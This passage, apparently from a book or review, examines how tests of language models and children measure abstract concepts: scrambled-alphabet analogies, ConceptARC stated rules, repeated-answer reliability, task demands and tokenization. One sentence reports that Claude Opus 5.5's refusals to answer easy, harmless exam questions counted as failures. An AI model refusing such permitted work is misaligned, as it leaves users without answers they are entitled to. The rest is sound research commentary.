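| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

A researcher who tested only the ordinary alphabet would have rated GPT-4o well above the children and nearly equal to the adults. With symbols, all four models fell behind the children, who did no worse than they had with the alphabet.

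Stevenson's group also tested the skills the analogies require. All the models could still apply a rule such as "repeat the last symbol," which doesn't depend on the order of the list. They had more trouble with rules about which symbol comes before another or two places after it. When the researchers asked directly which symbol came before or after another, Llama did badly, so its failures on the analogies may well have come from trouble finding positions in the list. Claude answered these questions about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies dropped from 68 to 46 percent, so such trouble can't fully explain Claude's errors.

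Stevenson's group limited each answer to ten tokens, so the models again could not work through the problem in writing, while children could look back at the list for as long as they liked. The models also sometimes applied a rule literally, as in "a b → a c; g h → g c," which no child or adult did. This answer is defensible, but it counted as wrong.

Stevenson and colleagues asked whether generalizing to unfamiliar material separates human from artificial intelligence. Results from 2026 suggest that it doesn't on this task.

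### Scrambled alphabets in 2026

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five recent models on Webb and colleagues' scrambled-alphabet problems, with 600 problems for each step size.

| Model | One step apart | Two steps apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
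| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

Four of the five models did better on the two-step problems than the people in Webb's study, who averaged 51.5 percent. Long's group mention no tool for running programs, but these models can reason before they answer. GPT-5.4 got 89 percent of the one-step problems right at its lowest reasoning setting and 99 percent at its highest. More reasoning evidently helps, which makes it more likely that the earlier tests underestimated some models.

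All 1,200 problems used one alphabet from a published set, so a model could have seen some of them in training. Long and colleagues therefore recommend trying other alphabets. GLM-5.3's score also fell by half when the step size changed, so one model's success doesn't show that others can solve these problems. Qwen solved only 3 percent of the two-step problems that involved correcting a wrong letter in a sequence. That score may understate its ability, because in Webb's study GPT-4 with its programming tool got all ten problems of that type wrong, but every answer followed a valid alternative rule.

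### Can association add up to a concept?

GPT-5.4 learned about alphabets largely by predicting text, which means learning what tends to occur together. If that can produce nearly perfect scores on an alphabet nobody uses, perhaps a concept is just a large number of associations.

Work on word vectors offers some support for this idea. A program can represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Imagine lists of only two numbers, the first for royalty and the second for being female. "Man" is (0, 0), "woman" is (0, 1), "king" is (1, 0) and "queen" is (1, 1). Then

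king − man + woman = (1, 0) − (0, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) = queen.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers with no such labels, but the sum is still often close to "queen". The program learned only which words tend to occur together, and that was enough to capture a relation. However, Johnson and colleagues note that the method worked well for countries and their capitals but less well for animals and their sounds, or for parts and wholes.

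The philosophers Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that association and inference are different in kind, and that we can tell them apart by what changes them. Suppose you eat lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and are violently sick. You later learn that someone had poisoned it, so you know the fish itself was harmless, but the smell still turns your stomach. Only experience can weaken this association, either through many harmless encounters with lutefisk (extinction) or by pairing it with something pleasant (counterconditioning). But if you infer from last night's rain that the ground is wet, and a friend tells you that a tarp covered it, you drop the conclusion at once.

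They then go through the ways of changing what a language model does:

- More training on text gradually weakens one continuation and strengthens another, which they count as extinction.
- Training on people's ratings discourages some answers and encourages others, which they count as counterconditioning.
- Changing a setting such as temperature alters the output without acting on any particular link, much as an electrode in the brain would.
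- Chatting looks like giving the model reasons, but they argue that it isn't.

They conclude that language models, if they think at all, probably think only by association. They regard association as a kind of thinking, so they are not denying that models think.

The argument depends on Gottlieb and colleagues' claim that nothing a person types to a model can become one of its beliefs. They accept that a model can read "1 → 3, 2 → 5, 3 → 7, 4 → ?" and answer 9, and that this doesn't look much like learning by association. But they hold that any beliefs a model has are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a conversation doesn't change the weights. Since nobody can act for a reason they don't believe, the message can't be the model's reason for changing its answer.

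This seems too strict. A person with severe amnesia may forget everything you say within minutes but can still withdraw a conclusion when you point out a mistake in it. We would call that responding to a reason, even though it left no lasting trace. A model might likewise hold something temporarily, in the activity that a prompt triggers, and use it as a person uses a belief. Training by rating and correction doesn't settle the matter either, because children learn long division partly that way, and they still learn a procedure.

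Cameron Buckner, another philosopher, rejects the sharp division. He holds that inference is a refined form of association, a view that Gottlieb's group set out as a rival. Lions usually leave giraffes alone because a giraffe's kick can kill, but some have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness that makes this distinction judges a new situation by its similarity to earlier ones, and treats the same animal as dangerous in one setting and as prey in another. Buckner considers that flexibility enough to count as inference, even though association produced it.

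Others require a rule that works on the form of a thought, whatever the thought is about. From "if the chair is wet, the floor is wet" and "the chair is wet," one can conclude that the floor is wet, and the same step works for any other pair of statements. Finding out whether models contain anything like this requires looking at their internal workings. Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that models don't use variables, the placeholders that such a rule needs, but *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports evidence that they do. It describes attention heads that turn words into variables according to how the words relate to each other, heads in later layers that continue the pattern in those variables, and others that turn the result back into a word. Given "red blue red, cat dog cat, cup pen," such a system could answer "cup" because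 the third item repeats the first, whether or not "cup" and "pen" are associated.

Judging a concept by whether it supports right answers in new cases leaves open what the concept is made of, and it could be built from associations. But having more associations wouldn't be enough, because a child could learn a thousand more things that go with chickens and still say "egg." The child's answer has to change when the relation does.

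Gottlieb's idea of looking at what changes an answer suggests a further experiment with scrambled alphabets. After a model has solved several problems, a researcher could mention that the alphabet contained a misprint and that "b" and "u" should trade places. A model that followed the correction would change exactly the answers that depend on those two letters. Extinguishing a learned association, by contrast, would take many examples. Gottlieb and colleagues could still reply that the model's weights had not changed, but by that standard no answer given in a conversation could count as an inference, however well it followed the correction.

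## Correct answers that hide a wrong rule or an unreliable skill

A solver can complete an analogy puzzle correctly using a different rule from the one the puzzle's author intended. To learn how often this happens, Melanie Mitchell's group had language models state their rule along with their answer (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*).

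The group used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles using small colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, and the designers meant them to be easy for people. People saw the grids as pictures, while the models read them as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on up to 9 for brown. The digits are only labels for colors, so nothing in a puzzle should depend on 1 being smaller than 2.

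The researchers then sorted the stated rules into three groups. An intended rule uses the concept behind the puzzle, an unintended rule fits the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. The table's first column gives the percentage of all puzzles each solver got right, and the other columns cover only those right answers.

| Solver | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
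| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 76 | 73 | 21 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 72 | 20 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 80 | 10 | 9 |
| People | 73 | 91 | 4 | 5 |

o3 scored slightly higher than people, but 27 percent of its correct grids came with a rule that didn't capture the idea behind the puzzle, compared with 9 percent of people's correct grids.

The human figures leave out the 19 percent of people's rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, the human rate would be 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. That's unlikely, since many people may not have bothered to write a clear explanation, but the true gap could be smaller than the table shows.

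### The color in the middle

In one puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to choose the second smallest of the digits that appear least often, or the only one if there is just one. This produced the right grid. The made-up rows below show how that can happen.

| Colors | Digits | Color in the middle | Claude's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue, red, green | 1 2 3 | Red | Red |
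| Blue, blue, yellow, blue, blue | 1 1 4 1 1 | Yellow | Yellow |
| Red, yellow, gray | 2 4 5 | Yellow | Yellow |
| Yellow, red, gray | 4 2 5 | Red | Yellow (wrong) |

If the first two rows are the examples and the third is the test, both rules fit the examples and pass the test. Claude's rule fails only on the last row, which has the same colors as the third in a different order.

Someone looking at colored squares probably wouldn't think of this rule, because red isn't smaller than yellow. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might find the same shortcuts if they were given digits, but nobody has tested this. The comparison therefore can't show whether people differed from the models because they are human or because they saw pictures. Either way, a correct grid doesn't prove that the solver used the intended concept.

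Claude also used shortcuts that didn't involve digits. In one puzzle, it had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. It chose the color that filled the smallest share of the box around it, which works when the shapes on top hide much of the bottom one. This rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, so a higher score on them would not have revealed the shortcut.

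Beger's group doesn't call unintended rules mistakes, and any small set of examples will fit more than one rule. The score becomes misleading when someone takes it as evidence that the solver has a concept such as "middle." A solver with that concept should still answer correctly when two colors are swapped.

### Does the stated rule explain the answer?

A model might solve a puzzle using one rule but state a different one. To check for this, the researchers compared each grid a model produced with the rule it stated. On the text puzzles, the grid matched the stated rule in 92 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the model, whether or not the grid was correct.

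When the grid is correct, this match proves less than it seems to. In the middle-color puzzle, the intended rule and Claude's rule about digits give the same answer, so the answer doesn't show which one Claude used. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell describes stated rules as only "a first approximation" to an explanation.

The wrong grids are better evidence. The published percentages imply that o3's grid was right about 96 percent of the time when it stated the intended rule and about 55 percent when it stated an unintended one. The figures are 95 and 54 percent for Gemini and 77 and 36 percent for Claude. If the models had been using the intended rule and merely describing it strangely, their grids should have been right about equally often in both cases. The stated rules probably do have something to do with how the models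 reached their answers, though the gap might instead arise because hard puzzles produce both strange rules and wrong grids.

In another experiment, which didn't rely on stated rules, Beger's group replaced the ten digits in puzzles with symbols such as question marks and ampersands, and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model. The puzzles came from ARC, the better-known set on which ConceptARC is based. GPT-5.2 solved 77 and 81 percent in two runs with digits, but only 63 and 67 percent with symbols. Some of its success therefore depended on the digits, possibly because it had trained on puzzles in that format. Unfamiliar symbols may also be harder to work with, as with analogies in scrambled alphabets. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the puzzles with symbols, so shortcuts based on digits can't explain its whole score.

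The three original models scored much lower when they had to work from pictures. With programming tools, o3 got 29 percent of the grids right, Claude 7 percent and Gemini 6 percent. But o3 stated the intended rule for 40 percent of the puzzles, Claude for 14 percent and Gemini for 24 percent. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so here their scores understated how often they found the rule.

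### A picture test for three-year-olds

In *KiVA*, Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024) divided a similar task into steps and gave it to models, adults and children aged three to five. Their puzzles show everyday objects and toys that change in color, size, number or orientation. Suppose one toy becomes two. The first question is what changed (the number), and the second is how it changed (there is one more). For the third, participants see a new object and choose the picture that shows the same change.

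All three questions are multiple choice, so nobody has to judge whether a written rule captures the right idea. Participants who miss the first question skip the second but still answer the third, in case they can see the pattern but can't describe it. The third question can also reveal someone who picks the right picture after misidentifying the change, though a guesser would pick the right picture about a third of the time.

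The models included OpenAI's GPT-4V and o1. They were good at identifying what had changed, but had more trouble saying how it had changed and applying the same change to a new object. Children and adults did much better at all three steps. The best model, o1, did better with color and size than with number, rotation and reflection, and none of the models matched three-year-olds on number and reflection. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Scoring each step separately is still useful, because a single score would not have shown that the models could often identify what had changed.

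### Soup, stew and a stove

People usually found the intended rule in ConceptARC, but they are less consistent about everyday situations. In a 2025 conference paper, *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, Studdiford and Lupyan tested people and models on a series of such situations. The models were sometimes right for the wrong reason and sometimes made glaring mistakes, often of the same kinds that people made.

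The two psychologists followed this up by testing 142 people and 46 models in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. In one question, soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder? The correct answer is colder, because the soup isn't on the stove. People got 71 percent of such questions right on average, but 79 percent answered correctly when the soup was replaced with coffee and fewer than 1 percent did when it was replaced with stew.

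People did much better when asked the reverse question. When told that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, they could usually work out that the soup was on the table. Carelessness alone can't explain the errors, because in a second group, people who missed a question tended to miss it again later in the session, and some wrote out reasons for their wrong answer.

The stew result may not be a failure of reasoning, though. Guessing between two answers would give 50 percent, so a score below 1 percent means nearly everyone chose "warmer." They may have assumed that Ali was heating the stew, which is a common reason to turn on a stove, whereas few people heat coffee that way. A detail that is irrelevant under a strict reading can be useful evidence in daily life. Studdiford and Lupyan similarly argue that ignoring details rarely helps with everyday problems.

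They also looked inside the models, mainly one of Google's Gemma 4 models, and examined the attention heads that Sahin's group had studied. Some heads responded mostly to changes that affect the answer, such as replacing "north" with "south," and others to changes that don't, such as replacing a painting with a mountain. The model's answers quickly became less like people's when they disabled the heads that respond to irrelevant changes. Disabling the heads that respond to relevant changes affected the resemblance less than disabling heads at random.

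Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching. Their evidence about mechanisms comes only from models, since they couldn't disable parts of a person's brain. People and models could make the same mistakes for different reasons. The strongest models also made fewer of these mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent right and GPT-5.2 got 87 percent, both well above the human average.

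These results weaken the claim that people understand while models only associate. If answering that the stew on the table would get warmer showed that a model has no real concept of heating, then nearly everyone who answered the stew question would lack the concept too. People can recognize such a mistake when they stop to think, so it shows only that they didn't apply the general rule that time. The same may be true of a model. ConceptARC still gives some reason to think that people use the intended concept more often than models do, but the difference is one of degree and was found on one kind of puzzle.

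The stew question also complicates the reasoning behind exams, because a teacher who asks only about coffee might wrongly conclude that a student understands what a stove heats.

### Five right answers in a row

A correct answer could come from a rule that the model won't use next time. When Beger's group ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times on only about 55 percent of the puzzles.

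If a model is right with probability *p* on each independent try, its chance of *n* right answers in a row is *p*ⁿ. A model that is right 90 percent of the time will get five in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

| Right on one try | Five in a row | Sixteen in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 19% |
| 95% | 77% | 44% |
| 98% | 90% | 72% |
| 99% | 95% | 85% |

One good exchange hardly helps to tell a model that is right 90 percent of the time from one that is right 99 percent of the time, because either would probably have produced it. Even five right answers in a row are more likely than not from the 90 percent model, and its chance of getting every answer right only drops below 5 percent at 29 answers. The difference in reliability may not matter to someone who wants a single recipe, but it would matter a great deal to a company that runs a model thousands of times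 a day.

In practice, tries are often not independent. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to eight models with publicly available weights. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 percent.

If the model's successes had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1 percent of the puzzles. It had evidently found a dependable rule for some puzzles. For many others, its rule worked only sometimes, or it made mistakes applying a good one.

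Another result suggests that partial rules are at least part of the problem. When Mondorf and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, it fully solved 2 percent of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it solved 58 percent. The additional examples rule out shortcuts that happen to fit the first three.

A model that answers inconsistently may still have formed general ideas. In Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that called for the same operation, such as moving or recoloring an object, tended to produce similar internal activity even when they looked different. Mondorf's group has not yet shown that the model uses this similarity to find its answers.

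### Easy questions, sixteen times over

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can get easy questions right every time. Its 544 questions are grouped into 136 sets of four close variants. In one set, a question asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and another asks for the color of every vowel in a phrase.

The researchers, all at Google, asked 18 models each question six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would answer every question in a set correctly on all four of four tries, which requires 16 correct answers. The table gives the percentages for the top five models and two others.

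| Model | One question, one try | Whole set, 16 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 |

The top five averaged 86 percent on whole sets. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points behind on whole sets. Part of that gap came from Claude's refusals to answer, which counted as failures.

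If its tries had been independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would have completed only 70 percent of the sets. It did better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it missed nearly every time. When the sets contained variants of a question instead of repeats, a model that failed one was only slightly more likely to fail the others. Asking four versions of a question once each can therefore reveal more about a model than asking one version four times.

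A small change to a question can also make many models fail. In one set of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. All 18 models gave a total of 11 wrong answers in 324 tries on the other three.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these questions for lack of ability, because the models got at least one answer right in nearly every set. But one right answer in 16 is a very low standard. A model with a one-in-five chance on each try would meet it 97 percent of the time. About half of the shortfall on whole sets came from questions that a model missed on all six tries, and some of those may well be too hard for the model.

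Misreading a picture caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Claude Fable 5.2 classified the errors, and Gemini 4 Carbon attributed nearly the same share to misread pictures. The share is high partly because 58 percent of the questions included a picture, but the leading models also did worse on sets with pictures than on sets without them.

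More reasoning helped the models little on vision tasks. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its score on whole sets from 55 to 98 percent in math and symbol tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent in vision. In 8 percent of the wrong answers, models accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question instead of the changed one, much as GPT-3.5 did with Ullman's transparent bag.

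The exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because it includes only questions that at least one trial model had missed. Most of the 18 models came out later, so the questions weren't chosen to defeat those models, but newer models may share weaknesses with older ones.

The exam also doesn't show that models are less reliable than people, because nobody gave people the variants or repeated the questions. Four people answered only the first question in each set, without tools, and got 91 percent right. That figure is somewhat inflated because Kelly's group had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four could answer. If people were right 91 percent of the time on each variant independently, they would get all four right on a single try only 68 percent of the time.

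People and models find different things easy. On the first set of questions, including those the group later dropped, people were most accurate with pictures and least accurate with math and symbols, while the models showed the opposite pattern. Someone who expects a model to find the same things easy as a person does would trust it most on picture questions, where it is most likely to be wrong.

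## When the test hides what a model knows

Until they are about 8 to 10 months old, babies don't reach for a toy after someone covers it. Piaget inferred that they don't yet have object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when hidden. Nine-month-olds do search, but if they have found a toy in one place and then watch someone hide it in another, they often look in the first place again.

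A baby who fails to search may still know where the toy is, because searching also requires planning and carrying out a reach. Renée Baillargeon avoided this problem by measuring how long babies looked at an event. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes how she showed them a screen that moved like a drawbridge, with an object behind it. Babies as young as three and a half months looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the object stood.

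Looking times can also overstate what babies understand, because babies look longer at things that are new or eye-catching. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* cites an experiment in which six-month-olds looked longer at impossible events, but also at events with a new object. Its own measure, the size of babies' pupils, gave evidence of object permanence at 18 months but not at 10. The age at which babies seem to understand object permanence thus depends heavily on what researchers measure.

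A moving container was a similar obstacle for dogs because it distracted them. *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy* notes that dogs can usually find an object after watching someone hide it. But Voudouris and colleagues cite an experiment in which using a container made dogs worse at finding an object, even when they could see it being moved.

### The demand gap

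Hu and Frank predicted that task demands, or whatever a test requires besides the capacity under study, would hurt weaker language models more than stronger ones, just as they hurt younger children more than older ones. They tested four abilities in two ways each:

| Ability | High-demand test | Low-demand test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of several answers |
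| Resist a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers |
| Predict the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Read off the probability of the right word |
| Recognize a grammatical sentence | Ask which of two is more grammatical | Compare the two sentences' probabilities |

The low-demand tests work because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can use these probabilities to calculate the model's probability for a whole sentence, without asking it a question.

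One pair of sentences was "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs." A sentence's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The numbers below are made up. A number closer to zero means a higher probability.

| Sentence | "Rachelle had bought that" | "chair" or "chairs" | Period | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
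| Grammatical | −21.0 | −6.2 | −1.0 | −28.2 |
| Ungrammatical | −21.0 | −9.7 | −1.0 | −31.7 |

The totals differ by 3.5, so the model assigns the grammatical sentence about 33 times the probability of the ungrammatical one (*e*³·⁵ ≈ 33) and passes. The sentences differ in only one word, so the rarity of a name like "Rachelle" can't affect the result.

Suppose a researcher asks the same model which of two sentences is more grammatical, and the model tends to answer "1." When the grammatical sentence comes first, the model gives "1" a log probability of −0.4 and "2" a log probability of −1.2, so it answers correctly. When the order is reversed, the log probabilities are −0.5 and −1.0, so it answers incorrectly. It scores 50 percent over both orders, the same as guessing, although its probabilities clearly distinguish the two sentences.

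The demand gap is the score on the low-demand test minus the score on the high-demand test. Hu and Frank usually measured both scores in log odds. If a model gets a share *p*ₗ right on the low-demand test and *p*ₕ right on the high-demand test, then

demand gap = ln(*p*ₗ / (1 − *p*ₗ)) − ln(*p*ₕ / (1 − *p*ₕ)).

For word prediction, they subtracted the log probabilities of the right word instead.

Measuring the gap in log odds makes it less likely to shrink merely because both scores are near 100 percent. A small model that scores 70 and 50 percent has a gap of 0.85 in log odds, or 20 percentage points. A large model that scores 95 and 90 percent has a gap of 0.75, or 5 percentage points.

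The 13 models came from five families and had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The gap was significantly smaller in larger models on every task except resisting a tempting answer. In the Pythia models, though, the gap hardly changed with size on most tasks. Hu and Frank suggest this may be because the Pythia models had trained on much less text.

Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training. The low-demand tests revealed its abilities with digit patterns and word prediction earlier than the high-demand tests did, much as infants' looking times suggest object permanence at a younger age than their searching does.

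However, the two kinds of grammar test may measure different knowledge. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared them in 21 models with up to 405 billion parameters. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, and larger ones did better when asked about grammar. But the two methods often disagreed about individual sentences, with a kappa of about 0.25. Song and colleagues conclude that what a model uses to answer questions about grammar is distinct from what it uses to produce sentences. So when a model scores low on one test, that test may be measuring different knowledge from the other, rather than measuring the same knowledge badly.

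### How a model reads a number

Some task demands affect models but not children. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, and one token may contain several digits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 divide long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, whereas people usually group them from the right. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that adding commas changes the groups:

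| | Groups without commas | Groups with commas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

Without commas, the last group contains only the ones digit in each of the two numbers being added, but both the tens and ones digits in their sum. With commas, the groups line up. On 90 addition problems, commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76 to 98 percent and GPT-4's from 84 to 99 percent.

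GPT-3.5's mistakes also suggest that the grouping caused them. When the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, the model did about as well without commas as with them. When the sum was longer than both numbers, it got only 8 percent right without commas, and in nearly every wrong answer the first three digits were right and the fourth, where the second group begins, was wrong.

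Tokenization can also change what a model has to learn. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, point out that a model with a single token for 578 must work out all three digits in one step, while a model that writes one digit at a time can take three steps. They trained small models on three-digit addition, varying how they split the question and the answer into tokens. Models that had to produce the whole answer at once learned less reliably, regardless of how the question was split.

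Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the form of the answer drives the effect, but the form of the question evidently matters too. Among the best-trained models that produced the whole answer at once, those that read single digits averaged 99 percent, compared with 85 percent for those that read whole numbers.

Researchers rarely account for these differences. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 conference papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only about 10 percent reported how the models they tested split numbers, and 69 percent compared models that split them differently without mentioning the difference. A model that seems worse at arithmetic in such a comparison may just have had a harder task to learn.

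### When lower demands don't help

If task demands explain a failure, removing them should reveal the capacity that seemed missing. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a case where this didn't happen. Two- and three-year-olds usually extend a new word to other objects of the same shape. They have learned that balls are round, and also that an object's name usually depends on its shape. Psychologists call the second kind of knowledge, a generalization about generalizations, an overhypothesis.

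Cacioli trained small language models, with 3 to 26 million parameters, on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing." The word for a blicket's shape was always "mundi," but the words for its color and texture varied. Other made-up nouns followed the same rule with other shapes. The test compared the probabilities the models gave to two shape words after a noun, so the models didn't have to follow instructions or produce an answer.

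On the low-demand test, the models chose the right shape every time for nouns they had trained on. When Cacioli instead checked each model's most probable word, even the best of five training runs gave the right shape for only 66 percent of the questions. For new nouns, the models were right only 51 to 52 percent of the time, about what guessing would give.

The result for new nouns is weaker evidence than it seems, because the main test gave no example of what each new noun meant. A child who knows that shape matters still can't know the shape of a "zull" before seeing one, so she would score 50 percent too.

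In a fairer follow-up experiment, the models first read a sentence describing a zull, a new noun. The average rank of the right shape word among the candidates then improved from 5.65 to 4.28. But it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models had apparently become more likely to repeat the shape word they had just read, without connecting it to zulls.

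The new nouns may still have been an obstacle, because the models had never trained on them and their internal representations of them were nearly identical. A model that can't tell "zull" from another new word can't learn that only zulls have a certain shape. Repeating the follow-up with new nouns that the models can tell apart would show whether this was the problem.

Researchers can avoid the difficulty of made-up words by testing familiar ones. Children use plurals correctly by age two, but they don't reliably pass the "wug test," which asks for the plural of a made-up word, until first grade. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (Vázquez Martínez and Yang, 2026) therefore used recorded conversations between 12 young children and their mothers. It compared the probabilities that each of 45 models gave to "the" and "a" wherever a child had said either word before a noun.

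The researchers checked whether a model combined nouns freely with both "the" and "a," and whether it switched between the two about as often as people do in conversation. For example, after a mother offers to make a gate, a child who has found one says "Found a gate," and "the gate" would sound odd. The children met both standards, but no model trained on a childlike amount of text did. Two models trained on far more text also met both. The test required no instructions or new words, so it is hard to blame task demands for the failures of the models trained on less text.

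### When an easier test is too easy

Lowering the demands of a test can let a model pass by association. In another of Cacioli's experiments, some nouns went with a fixed texture instead of a fixed shape. The models chose the right texture 98 to 100 percent of the time when the question used a familiar sentence pattern, but only 14 to 24 percent when it gave just the noun. They had apparently relied on the sentence pattern, so a researcher who always included it would have concluded that they knew which nouns went with textures.

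Hu and Frank's study contains a similar warning. In one of their puzzles, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50. Small models slightly preferred right answers to tempting ones. But they preferred unusual answers even more strongly, so they probably hadn't solved the puzzles.

Even a test with low demands can produce results that are hard to interpret. *BabyReasoningBench* has 19 tasks with 11 questions each, and a model's answer is the choice to which it assigns the highest probability. Two small models averaged 54 and 52 percent, though one had trained on ten times as much text as the other. But the model with more training got 2 of 11 questions about causal structure right, while the other got 9.

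Ten of the 11 questions in each task are variations on the first, so they aren't independent. A model that tends toward one kind of answer for an irrelevant reason could get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. The model with less training got all 11 questions about conservation of number right, but it may have done so either because it understood them or because it assigned a higher probability to answers like "the same".

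### Removing an obstacle or adding a hint

A change that only removes an obstacle shouldn't help a system that lacks the capacity. Commas give a model no information about how to add, but they might help by making the numbers look more familiar or by giving the model more tokens to process. Singh and Strouse tested both explanations and found that the benefit came from how the digits were grouped. Dollar signs and number signs worked about as well as commas, although people rarely write numbers that way. Separators that grouped the digits from the left added as many tokens but didn't help.

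Other changes to a test do give the model information about the answer. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, asked models to name words from their definitions. One definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times in a row, but when told that the word began with "u," it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 tries. It never gave that answer in another 20 tries without the letter or with a wrong letter.

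Six models each retried English words they had failed to name 21 times. They named 62 percent of the words when given the correct first letter, 11 percent when given no hint, and 5 percent when given a wrong letter.

Xia and colleagues then gave the same kind of hint for words that weren't the answer. The first letter of a made-up word never led the models to produce that word in 1,600 English trials. The first letter of a real but wrong word led them to produce it 14 to 21 percent of the time, compared with 53 to 73 percent for the right word on the same questions. When given the right letter, the models might have retrieved the word or searched for one that fit both the letter and the definition. Either way, they must have known the word and something about its meaning, so their earlier failures didn't come from complete ignorance.

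Each kind of help needs its own control:

| Help | How it might raise the score without the capacity | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commas in a number | By adding tokens or making it look familiar | Use other symbols, or group from the left |
| A choice of answers | By letting the model eliminate wrong ones | Replace the right answer with a plausible wrong one |
| The first letter of a word | By narrowing the search | Give a wrong letter, or the first letter of another word |

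Xia and colleagues also used the second control, replacing the right word with a plausible wrong one. Models chose the replacement 28 to 41 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When the right word was available, models chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they chose the replacement, so elimination explains only part of their success.

The dog experiment suggests that researchers can also add the suspected obstacle to a task the subject can already do. For example, if a model can add small numbers, a researcher could split those numbers awkwardly. A drop in accuracy would show that the splitting causes errors even when the model can do the arithmetic.

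Asking a model whether it knows an answer is an unreliable way to find out. Xia and colleagues let models report that a word was on the tip of their tongue. When models failed to name a word, they gave this report about equally often whether or not they could recognize the word in a multiple-choice test.

### Do the gaps matter for large models?

The shrinking gap in Hu and Frank's study suggests that large models should have less trouble with task demands, and Song and colleagues' results for grammar support this. Singh and Strouse found that commas helped later versions of GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5, but the benefit grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which they presumed was a smaller model. Testers often can't compare probabilities in the leading commercial models because most companies don't release them.

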